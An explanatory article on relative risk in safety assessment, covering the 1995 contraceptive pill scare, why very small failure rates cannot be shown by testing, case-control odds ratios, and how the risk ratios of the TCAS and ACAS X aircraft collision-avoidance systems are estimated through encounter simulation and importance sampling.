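# Relative risk as a measure of safety when rare-event probabilities cannot be established

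## Absolute risk, relative risk and the difficulty of measuring rare events

Relative risk, also called the risk ratio, is the probability of a harmful event in one situation divided by the probability of the same event in another. A ratio below 1 means the first situation is less risky than the second, and a ratio above 1 means it is riskier. Epidemiologists use relative risk to compare people who take a drug with people who do not. Safety engineers use it to compare a new machine with an old one, or the risk with and without a protective device.

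The probabilities in the ratio are absolute risks, meaning the probability or rate of harm per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity over which harm can occur, such as flight hours, miles or patients. Regulators often set limits on absolute risk. The best-known limit in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, or one per billion hours. The highest absolute risk that a regulator or operator accepts is called a target level of safety.

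Nobody can directly measure whether a system stays under such a ceiling for the rarest accidents. Assessors often compare risks instead, claiming for example that a system carries a fifth of the risk of some baseline, without claiming to know either risk. The baseline may be the absence of the system, an earlier version, a human doing the same job or a level of risk already approved by a regulator. Such a claim can be sound, depending on what the two sides of the comparison have in common and how much harm, or simulated harm, the assessor has been able to count.

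### The 1995 pill warning

The standard example of the difference between relative and absolute figures comes from medicine. In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the newer hormones desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of blood clots in the legs or lungs. According to Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances*, the committee wrote to 190,000 family doctors, pharmacists and public health directors and made an urgent announcement to the media. *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) reports that the committee issued the warning before the studies it was based on were published, and that many doctors received their letter only after the news reports.

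Behind the doubling stood these numbers. Out of every 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills, about 1 had a clot. Out of every 7,000 on the third generation, about 2 did. Write R₀ for the risk under the baseline (the older pills) and R₁ for the risk with the newer ones:

- risk ratio = R₁ / R₀ = (2/7,000) / (1/7,000) = 2
- risk difference = R₁ − R₀ = 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000

The risk difference, or marginal risk, is the amount of risk the newer pill adds. "Twice the risk" and "one more case among 7,000 women" both describe the same data correctly, but they leave very different impressions, and the public heard the first.

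Many women stopped taking the pill. Scientific American gives an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. Laurance (1997), in *Health* for the Independent, covered a report that estimated 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions. The two abortion estimates differ but have the same order of magnitude. Pregnancy also causes clots, at about twice the rate of the third-generation pill by one estimate (12 in 20,000 against 6), so a woman who gave up contraception and became pregnant raised the risk she was trying to avoid. The committee's ratio compared the newer pill with the older one, so it was no guide for a woman choosing between the newer pill and no pill. British health authorities later accepted the newer pills again as a first-line choice while confirming the concern about clots, according to *Third generation OCs safe, health officials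 say*.

HealthDay's *Newest Birth Control Pill Linked to Blood Clots* later reported a reanalysis of 13 studies that found 3 clots per 10,000 users of second-generation pills and 5 per 10,000 users of third-generation pills, a ratio of 1.7. The Conversation's *Don't panic about the pill* described a still later study, in which the baseline rate was 3 to 5 clots a year per 10,000 women who were neither pregnant nor on the pill. Older pills doubled that rate and newer ones roughly doubled it again, to 6 to 10 and 12 to 20 per 10,000. The 1995 figures, on the same scale, were about 1.4 and 2.9. The absolute estimates therefore rose by a factor of four to seven, while the ratio between the two kinds of pill stayed close to 2. Part of the rise may reflect different populations and periods of observation, but anything that raised both absolute figures by the same factor would not have changed the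 ratio.

Later evidence challenged the ratio. After the warning, the third generation's share of pill use in British general-practice records fell from 53% to 14%. If the newer pills doubled the risk, that shift should have cut the number of clots among pill users by about a quarter. The records showed no significant change. After adjustment for age, the ratio between the two periods was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.78 to 1.39. A fall of a quarter lies right at the edge of that interval, so the result counts against a doubling but is compatible with a smaller increase. In 1999 the British medicines regulator lowered its estimate of the relative risk to 1.7. Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link* summarises another analysis of a large British database, which again found a higher risk with the newer pills.

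A stable ratio can also go with very unequal absolute benefits. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) use data on drugs that lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. Treatment multiplied the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6 both in patients whose untreated risk was 15 in 1,000 and in those whose untreated risk was 200 in 1,000. This lowered the risk by 6 in 1,000 in the first group and 80 in 1,000 in the second, so doctors would have to treat 167 lower-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 higher-risk patients. Someone who knows only the ratio cannot tell how much a patient would benefit.

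### Why testing cannot reach very small probabilities

If absolute risk matters this much for decisions, the obvious course is to measure it. For very small probabilities the obstacle is simple arithmetic.

Suppose a system runs for n hours without a failure, and its true probability of failure in any one hour is p. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand hours without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 per hour.

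Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand machines. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Two papers of 1993 examined whether a better method could get around this for software, which fails through design mistakes rather than wear. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center use the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They take a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and calculate that a tester would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years,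 but one failure is far too few for a decent estimate.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to the same place by a different road. In Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the reasoning is Bayesian: an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out ignorant and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives a further t hours is

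t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. This bound differs from the classical one by a factor of about three, which is too small a difference to help in practice.

A Bayesian can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but then the belief does the work. In an example from the same paper, an assessor is prepared to test for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours. That assessor has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which keeps only those parts of a prior belief that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst about the rest, makes the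 dependence on belief explicit without removing it.)

A target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour looks moderate when applied to a whole fleet, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the objection that it is too strict to be meaningful. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, that rate gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

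Both papers then go through the other kinds of evidence that engineers rely on.

**Finding and fixing faults.** Software improves as programmers remove bugs, and statistical models can project the improvement forward. The returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of all faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extend the trend from a published debugging experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. A flight-control program that must meet the ten-hour requirement would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.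 On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Software can be made redundant by having several teams write separate versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them fail together about 3 times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers can measure the failure rate of each version, but the combined figure also depends on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the hourly risk could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. They also cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more coinciding failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

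A tester also cannot check whether versions fail independently when coinciding failures are this rare. Suppose single versions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the true rate of coinciding failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely produce no coinciding failures. The tester would be tempted to assume independence and report a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

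Even a perfect record on earlier projects supports only modest confidence in a manufacturer's next one. With n successes in n earlier projects and no other knowledge, the expected probability of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, far higher than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini add that even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the new project as a fair draw from the same population as the old ones.

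They attribute the difficulty to a "paucity of evidence", which better statistical techniques cannot remedy. The guidance for airliner software at the time already set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the ground that available methods could not support one, and called for good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later standard that takes the same position, stating that methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

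### How a ratio can be known when its terms are not

Many accidents need two things to go wrong. First a dangerous situation arises, say two aircraft on converging paths, and then someone or something fails to deal with it. Let λ be the rate at which dangerous situations arise per hour, and let q be the chance that one of them ends in harm. Then

risk = λ × q

Let q₀ be the chance of harm without a safety system and q₁ the chance with it. If the system does not affect how often dangerous situations arise, λ is the same on both sides and

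risk ratio = (λ × q₁) / (λ × q₀) = q₁ / q₀

The rate λ has cancelled. It can be unknown to within a factor of a hundred and the ratio does not move.

As an invented example, suppose nobody knows whether dangerous encounters happen once in 10,000 flight hours or once in a million. Engineers simulate 10,000 encounters, and 400 end in a collision without the safety system and 80 with it. The collision risk without the system could then be anywhere from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and the risk with it is just as uncertain. The ratio of the two risks is 0.2 whatever the encounter rate. The risk difference is proportional to the encounter rate λ, so it could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Among engineering fields, aircraft collision avoidance has developed this approach furthest.

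Any other factor that multiplies both risks equally also leaves their ratio unchanged. If hospitals miss half of the clots among users of each kind of pill, both measured absolute risks will be half their true values, but the ratio will still be correct.

The word "equally" matters here because the assumption can fail in several ways. People who have a safety system may change their behaviour and get into more dangerous situations than before, so that λ differs between the two sides. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point about replacing an alarm in an industrial plant. They write that the requirement that the new alarm must not increase the risk is often ambiguous, though it seems obvious. An alarm can miss a danger or sound for no reason, and the effect of either failure on the plant depends on the display and the operators' training. The comparison is fairly easy only when the new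 alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one.

The mix of situations does not cancel out of the ratio either. Suppose encounters are either simple or awkward, and 4% of each type end in a collision without the safety system. The system cuts this to 0.4% in simple encounters but has no effect in awkward ones. If nine encounters in ten are simple, the overall ratio is 0.19. If only half are simple, it is 0.55. An assessor can therefore work out the ratio without knowing how many encounters occur, but needs to know what proportion are of each type.

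Risk ratios also behave differently for devices that prevent harm and devices that cause it. A device that stops a fixed share of accidents multiplies the risk by the same number wherever it is used, but the ratio for a device that adds a danger of its own depends on the existing risk. Suppose a device causes one accident in a million hours regardless of the existing risk. Where the existing risk is 10 in a million hours, the ratio is 1.1. Where it is 1 in 10 million, the ratio is 11, though the device adds almost the same harm. Colnet and colleagues generalize this with a model based on Russian roulette. In their model, the natural quantity to carry from one group to another is the risk ratio for a helpful treatment, and the ratio of the chances of escaping harm for a harmful one. When events are rare, a constant ratio of those chances means a nearly constant risk difference. A risk ratio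 above 1 therefore transfers less well between groups than a ratio below 1.

Epidemiology has a second way to find the ratio of two risks without knowing either one, and it needs no simulation. Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, published it in 1951. Most diseases are rare in any one year, so a researcher who follows healthy people until some fall ill must enrol a great many of them. A year of observing 100,000 men over 40 might yield 50 to 75 new cases of lung cancer. In a later paper for the Third Berkeley Symposium, Cornfield described the alternative, a case-control study. The researcher starts with people who already have the disease and people who do not, and finds out what proportion of each group belongs to some class of interest, such as smokers.

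Such a study cannot give the incidence of the disease, meaning the rate of new cases, because the researcher decides how many sick and healthy people to include. It can still give the ratio of the rates in two groups. For example, in an invented population of one million women, 200,000 use a newer pill and 800,000 use an older one.

| | Newer pill | Older pill |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the population | 200,000 | 800,000 |
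| Women with a clot | 40 | 80 |
| Absolute risk | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sample: all 120 cases | 40 | 80 |
| Sample: 120 controls without a clot | 24 | 96 |

The researcher sees only the last two rows. The odds of using the newer pill are 40 to 80 among the cases and 24 to 96 among the controls, who mirror the population because nearly everyone in it is free of clots. Dividing the first odds by the second gives (40/80) / (24/96) = 2, the true risk ratio. If clots were ten times as common for everybody, there would be 400 and 800 cases, but a random sample of 120 cases would on average still contain 40 and 80. The controls would still be 24 and 96, so the answer would still be 2. The incidence cancels out of the calculation, much as λ did.

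Strictly, the quotient is an odds ratio, which approximates the risk ratio only when the disease is rare in both groups. If 4 of 10 people in one group fall ill and 5 of 90 in the other, the risk ratio is 7.2 but the odds ratio is 11.3. With 4 of 100 and 5 of 900, the risk ratio is still 7.2 but the odds ratio drops to 7.5. The rarity that prevents direct measurement therefore makes this approximation good. The controls are a weak point of the design because they must come from the same population as the cases. If healthy women who use the newer pill are less likely than other healthy women to agree to an interview, the ratio will be too high, and the error can't be detected from the table.

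Part of the evidence on the third-generation pill came from a matched case-control study by Spitzer and colleagues, *Third generation oral contraceptives and risk of venous thromboembolic disorders*, which included 471 cases from 10 centres in Germany and the United Kingdom. At a risk of 1 to 2 in 7,000, a researcher following women on the pill would have needed 1.6 to 3.3 million of them to collect that many cases.

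### How many events a ratio needs

All these methods still depend on counting harmful events. Suppose two systems run for the same number of hours, and the new one has a accidents and the old one b. The estimated ratio is a/b. Statisticians work out its uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for rare, independent events is about

√(1/a + 1/b)

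The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × standard error) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor. With 4 accidents against 10, the ratio is 0.4 and the standard error is √(0.25 + 0.1) = 0.59. The factor is then 3.2, and the interval runs from 0.13 to 1.3. The new system might be eight times as safe as the old one or somewhat more dangerous.

| Events, new system | Events, old system | Ratio | 95% interval |
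|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.13 to 1.3 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.36 to 0.45 |

More hours of exposure reduce the error only by producing more events, because the formula contains the event counts and not the hours. The smaller of the two counts contributes most of the error, so a very safe new system is hard to compare with any other. If neither system has had an accident, the ratio is zero divided by zero, however many hours both have run.

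For ultrareliable systems, a head-to-head comparison in ordinary operation is harder than the absolute measurement it was supposed to replace. If the old system fails once in a billion hours, observing ten failures takes about 10 billion hours, and the new system has to run equally long. Those 20 billion hours give a confidence interval for the relative risk that still includes 1, whereas the absolute bound takes 3 billion failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that experiments can show which design method, redundant versions or mathematical proof, gives more reliable software only when reliability is low or moderate. Above that, the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment.

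Taking a ratio removes uncertainty about factors common to both risks, but it doesn't reduce the number of events needed. A comparison becomes practical when the assessor can observe events more easily than in normal operation. The 10,000 simulated encounters above produced 400 collisions in one case and 80 in the other, which is enough to put the ratio between 0.16 and 0.25. At the lower of the two encounter rates, aircraft would have to fly for 10 billion hours to produce those 400 collisions. Simulation can replace those flight hours only if the simulated encounters resemble the ones that pilots meet.

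## Aircraft collision avoidance: how the risk ratio is calculated

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a device in airliner cockpits that tells the pilots to climb or descend when they risk colliding with another aircraft. It works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, calculates their distance and reads their altitude from the replies.

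*ACAS Safety Letter*, a newsletter from the years when European airlines were installing the system, gives the timing of its warnings. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point of approach and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point and instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. (International standards use the name ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system, for any equipment of this kind.)

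Engineers have expressed the safety of TCAS as a risk ratio since the first studies, which the American research organisation MITRE completed in 1983 and 1985. Carpenter (2004) explains in *ACAS safety studies* that the early estimates used no data on the existing risk of collision, and that clear advice about that risk has always been hard to get. MITRE could still estimate what fraction of the risk would remain once aircraft carried TCAS.

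In 1989 a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, proposed absolute limits on the rate of collisions that TCAS failed to prevent and on the rate of those it caused. The panel set the limits aside in 1993, reasoning that these rates depend heavily on how the authorities design and manage an airspace, so the limits constrained air traffic management more than they constrained TCAS. According to Carpenter, TCAS had never met them.

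An absolute figure for TCAS was also less necessary because ICAO requires air traffic control to keep aircraft apart safely enough without counting on TCAS, which is there for the cases where control fails. Planners therefore need to know that TCAS makes those cases less dangerous, rather than that it brings the total risk under a target.

### From radar data to a ratio

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), a study done at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows the calculation in detail. It compares two versions of the software. Version 7.1 was better at reversing an advisory, for example from climb to descend, when the other aircraft did not behave as expected. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to do this, and the fault probably contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Version 7.1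 also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

The calculation starts with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. Lincoln Laboratory fitted its model to nine months of radar data from across the United States, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. A computer can draw any number of new encounters from the model, each a pair of tracks lasting about a minute around the closest approach. Aircraft in this model can change their turn rate or vertical rate at any time, as real aircraft do, whereas those in earlier models made at most one manoeuvre per encounter.

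The next step is to simulate every encounter several times, first with no TCAS on either aircraft and then with various combinations of equipment. The simulator ran source code from a TCAS manufacturer, so it tested the actual collision avoidance logic. A simulated pilot who obeys an advisory waits five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. A pilot who does not obey continues on the original path.

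The analysts then count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. NMACs are more common than collisions, so they give a more precise ratio. Carpenter notes that the ratio rises as the distances that define an NMAC increase, so a count of NMACs should slightly understate the benefit of TCAS. He also mentions simulations from the 1980s that gave a ratio of 4, which would mean that TCAS quadrupled the risk. Those simulations would have counted encounters in which the aircraft missed each other by as much as 400 feet vertically and two nautical miles horizontally, which are not near-collisions in any ordinary sense.

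The last step is the division:

risk ratio = P(NMAC per encounter, with TCAS) / P(NMAC per encounter, without TCAS)

Espindle and colleagues found a probability of about 0.003 for the denominator, or three NMACs in every thousand encounters. The encounter rate cancels out.

### Importance sampling

With TCAS, the probability of an NMAC is far smaller than 0.003, which makes it harder to estimate by simulation. If TCAS removes 98.4% of NMACs, about 5 are left in every 100,000 encounters. A straightforward simulation of 500,000 encounters would then contain about 1,500 NMACs without TCAS but only about 24 with it. The random error on a count of 24 is around 20%.

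Importance sampling gets more information out of the same number of simulations. The analysts draw dangerous encounters much more often than the model would, and then give each one a smaller weight to make up for it. Let p(x) be the probability density of encounter x in the encounter model and q(x) its density in the distorted sample. Each encounter gets the weight

w = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated probability of an NMAC is the sum of the weights of all encounters that end in one, divided by the total number of encounters simulated. An encounter that turns up a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth.

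To choose the distorted distribution, Espindle and colleagues first simulated a million encounters drawn directly from the model, with TCAS on one of the two aircraft. Nearly all the NMACs came from encounters whose planned tracks already passed close together, so in the main sample they gave 95% of encounters a planned horizontal miss distance below 500 feet and 47.5% a planned vertical miss distance below 100 feet.

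Multiplying the two shares gives the fraction of the sample that would have been NMACs on the planned tracks, about 45%. In the radar data, the fraction was about 0.26%. These encounters therefore have an average weight of 0.0026/0.45, or roughly 0.006. The 500,000 simulations include about 225,000 of these encounters, compared with about 1,300 under direct sampling.

The distortion does not bias the result as long as the sampling covers every encounter that the model can produce. Otherwise some kinds of encounter would never appear, and weighting could not correct for their absence. Espindle and colleagues therefore kept a small share of the sample for encounters with large miss distances. As a check, they compared the two methods for the case without TCAS. Both converged to 0.0030, and importance sampling required only a fraction of the encounters.

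This is slightly above the 0.0026 in the radar data. The model fixes the separation of the two aircraft at one moment, 40 seconds into the encounter, and in a few cases a manoeuvre brings them closer together before or after that moment. Espindle and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for the risk ratio.

Importance sampling also tests the logic in a larger number of difficult encounters than direct sampling does. Engineers can look for a common fault in the encounters that TCAS failed to resolve, ideally before it causes an accident.

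### The results for version 7.1

Against a baseline of no TCAS on either aircraft, the risk ratio of version 7.1 was:

- 1.59% when both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots followed their advisories
- 9.61% when both had TCAS but one pilot ignored the advisory
- 12.29% when the other aircraft had no TCAS, only a transponder that reported its altitude

The ratios for version 7.0 were 1.61%, 9.85% and 12.46%. Two separate samples of encounters might well have hidden such small differences from version 7.1. Espindle and colleagues ran the same 500,000 encounters with both versions so that differences between samples could not affect the comparison. Most encounters ended with the same separation under either version. Where the other pilot ignored the advisory and the separations differed, version 7.1 gave the greater vertical separation in 91% of cases.

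TCAS can also cause an NMAC. Two aircraft may be about to pass each other with 300 feet to spare when an advisory, or one pilot's failure to follow it, brings them closer together. Each encounter is simulated with and without TCAS, a comparison unavailable to investigators of real accidents. This induced risk can therefore be separated from unresolved risk, meaning NMACs that happen in both cases.

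The table breaks the risk ratio into its parts and shows what they mean for a million encounters. Without TCAS, about 3,100 of them would end in an NMAC.

| Version 7.1, both aircraft equipped | Unresolved | Induced | Total | NMACs per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots respond | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% | about 40 unresolved, 10 induced |
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% | about 166 unresolved, 132 induced |

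When both pilots respond, TCAS prevents about 3,060 NMACs and causes about 10. When only one responds, that pilot carries out only half of a coordinated manoeuvre. The unresolved risk is then about four times as high, and the induced risk about fourteen times as high.

The boundary between the two kinds of risk is partly a matter of definition, because altimeters are not exact. Two aircraft whose altimeters show them 330 feet apart may be much closer. Analysts can therefore give each simulated encounter a probability of being an NMAC instead of a yes or no. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes this method. If S is the separation according to the altimeters, an NMAC happens when the altimeters' combined error is between S − 100 and S + 100 feet, provided the aircraft are close enough horizontally. The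 risk ratio is the sum of these probabilities with the system divided by their sum without it.

In one EUROCONTROL example, two aircraft are on course to pass with an indicated separation of 60 feet, and an advisory increases this to 330 feet. With the assumed altimeter errors, the formula gives an NMAC probability of about 52% before the advisory and 5% after it. The advisory helps, but strictly speaking the whole remaining 5% is induced risk. An NMAC at an indicated 330 feet requires an altimeter error between 230 and 430 feet, and with an error of that size the aircraft would not have had an NMAC on their original paths.

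EUROCONTROL considers that label misleading and counts such cases as unresolved unless the advisory made the aircraft cross each other's altitude. Both conventions give the same total, but induced shares from different studies may not be comparable.

### Ideal pilots and actual pilots

All the Lincoln Laboratory figures are logic risk ratios, which measure how well the collision avoidance program performs under stated assumptions that need not be realistic. These figures assume that pilots respond after exactly five seconds or not at all. A system risk ratio estimates performance in actual operation, where some aircraft have no TCAS, transponders may not report altitude, TCAS may fail to track the other aircraft, and some pilots respond late or follow the controller's instructions instead.

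A rough calculation from the Lincoln Laboratory ratios shows how much pilots matter. Suppose that every pilot follows nine advisories in ten, that two pilots in the same encounter decide independently, and that TCAS changes nothing if neither responds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the ratio becomes

0.81 × 1.59% + 0.18 × 9.61% + 0.01 × 100% = 4.0%

This is two and a half times the ideal figure. When only one aircraft has TCAS there is no second pilot to help, and the ratio rises from 12.29% to

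0.9 × 12.29% + 0.1 × 100% = 21%

Here the one advisory in ten that the pilot ignores accounts for nearly half of the remaining risk.

MITRE's first studies set out to estimate the system ratio using a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works down through the combinations of events that could lead to it until it reaches events whose probability an analyst can estimate. Carpenter had lost the original reports and took the results from later ICAO papers. In the traffic of 1985, TCAS would have reduced the probability of an NMAC to 24.9% of its value without TCAS. Most of the remaining risk came from aircraft that did not report their altitude, which TCAS cannot protect against. If all aircraft had reported their altitude, the figure would have been 5.3%, including 1.8% induced risk. Carpenter considers the 5.3% figure more relevant because the US government required altitude-reporting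 transponders along with TCAS.

Doubts arose in the late 1980s, when simulations based on British radar recordings seemed to contradict MITRE's findings. MITRE had assumed that horizontal and vertical miss distances were unrelated in close encounters, and that an aircraft was as likely to level off in a close encounter as at any other time. Carpenter writes that later work showed these assumptions were too simple. The dispute was about how the logic behaves when aircraft are under air traffic control, and for some years most studies concentrated on the logic ratio.

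In 1995 the company EDS completed a study for the British national air traffic service that again assessed the whole system, with particular attention to human error. The system risk ratio was 35.5%, so about a third of the original risk remained. The study left out encounters in which both aircraft have TCAS, where TCAS works best, so the figure is likely to be too pessimistic for an airspace where most airliners carry it. The study also left out equipment failures and the effect on third aircraft, which may make the figure too optimistic.

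The European ACASA project calculated both kinds of ratio. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) simulated encounters from a model fitted to about a year of radar recordings, and then combined the results with the probabilities of other events in a diagram that filled about 50 pages. They found these ratios:

| | Risk ratio | Of which induced |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, other aircraft without TCAS | 0.229 | 0.137 |
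| Logic, both aircraft with TCAS | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| System, European airspace as a whole | 0.299 | 0.045 |

The system ratio is higher than either logic ratio, but its induced part is lower than that of the first logic ratio. According to Carpenter, this is because some aircraft lack TCAS and some pilots ignore it, which leaves risk unresolved but also gives TCAS fewer chances to cause a collision.

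The system figure covers the whole airspace, including aircraft that the European rules did not oblige to carry TCAS. The operator of a single aircraft wants to know how much TCAS will reduce the risk to that aircraft. The ACASA ratio for this was 0.267 before other aircraft had TCAS, 0.278 after the first phase of the European requirement and 0.272 after the second. It hardly changes because two effects roughly offset each other. As more aircraft carry TCAS, their units give some protection to an aircraft without it, which lowers the baseline risk, but an aircraft with TCAS also gains from coordinating with them.

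The two kinds of ratio explain why official figures for TCAS can differ so much. *ACAS Safety Letter* states that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have it and both pilots follow their advisories, which is a ratio of 0.04. EUROCONTROL's *The European Experience in the Implementation of ACAS II* (2003) puts the reduction in European airspace at a factor of at least 3 after the first phase and forecasts a factor of more than 4 after the second. The lower factors are the better measure of TCAS's overall effect on safety because they cover the whole airspace, including encounters where those conditions are not met.

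### The ICAO limits

ICAO adopted minimum standards for the logic in 1997. Any new design had to reduce expected collisions to less than a given fraction of the number without the system. ICAO derived the limits from the performance of TCAS version 7 and added a small margin, so they are based on what was technically achievable rather than on how many collisions the public would accept.

| Other aircraft | ICAO limit | US encounters, version 7.1 (Espindle and colleagues) | European encounters (Arino and colleagues) |
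|---|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | 0.18 | 0.123 | 0.229 |
| TCAS, pilot does not respond | 0.32 | 0.096 | – |
| TCAS, pilot responds | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

ICAO's limits apply only under specified conditions, which include a standard set of simulated encounters and a pilot who responds exactly as intended. The ACASA project used a different encounter model, so the European figure of 0.229 does not show that TCAS failed the standard, even though it is above the limit of 0.18.

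The risk ratio depends heavily on the choice of encounters. For version 7.0 against aircraft without TCAS, the ratio was 23.1% in Lincoln Laboratory's earlier work with a European encounter model and 12.46% with the US model. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the larger share of aircraft in level flight in the US encounters, which was between 60% and 75%, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. TCAS has more difficulty predicting the altitude of an aircraft that is climbing or descending.

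Their own results suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. Within the US model, the ratio was 10.8% when the other aircraft flew level and 16.1% when it was climbing or descending. Even if the other aircraft had always been climbing or descending, the ratio would still have been well below 23.1%. Other differences between the models must account for the rest. One candidate is the collision rate built into each model, because the ratio is sensitive to it.

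ICAO set a higher limit on the ratio against an aircraft whose pilot ignores TCAS (0.32) than against one that does not have it (0.18). Carpenter takes this as a measure of how badly an unresponsive pilot undermines the TCAS on the other aircraft. In the US results the order is reversed. The improved reversal logic may have contributed, although the order is also reversed for version 7.0. Another possible reason is that the simulated aircraft with TCAS reported their altitude in steps of 25 feet and those without it in steps of 100 feet, and the finer steps make an aircraft easier to track.

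### ACAS X

The FAA has developed a successor to TCAS called ACAS X. TCAS follows rules written by engineers, whereas ACAS X takes its advisories from tables that a computer has optimised in advance. EUROCONTROL's 2022 report evaluated ACAS Xa, the version intended to replace TCAS II, for use in European airspace. The method is similar to the one from 2009, but the main comparison is with TCAS version 7.1 rather than with having no system.

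EUROCONTROL built a new encounter model from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, most of it from 2015 and 2016. Many of the recorded aircraft carried TCAS, and some of their pilots were following its advisories. The model's encounters were supposed to show what happens without TCAS, so where the recordings included an advisory, EUROCONTROL removed its effect from the track.

In the model for the safety tests, every pair of aircraft passes within 500 feet horizontally. Both systems give only vertical instructions, which hardly affect horizontal distance, so pairs that pass farther apart contribute almost nothing to the risk with either system. Leaving them out saves computing time. The safety tests took about 140 million simulations and three months in the cloud. The encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, ten times the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate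 a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly.

When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa had a safety benefit 16% to 24% greater than that of TCAS, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its satellite-based position by ADS-B. When one pilot did not respond, the gain was about 47%. The project's acceptance criteria express an improvement as a reduction in the remaining risk. If these percentages do the same, they correspond to risk ratios, relative to TCAS, of 0.76 to 0.84 when pilots followed their advisories and about 0.53 when one did not respond.

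The acceptance criteria came from SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, and were also mostly relative. The risk ratio had to be at least 5% lower than that of TCAS, with no increase in either the induced or the unresolved part. EUROCONTROL used the criteria as a guide and looked in particular for conditions in which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS. It found one, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The difference was about a tenth of the overall gain. ACAS Xa also gave a resolution advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The missing advisories all concerned aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from their absence.

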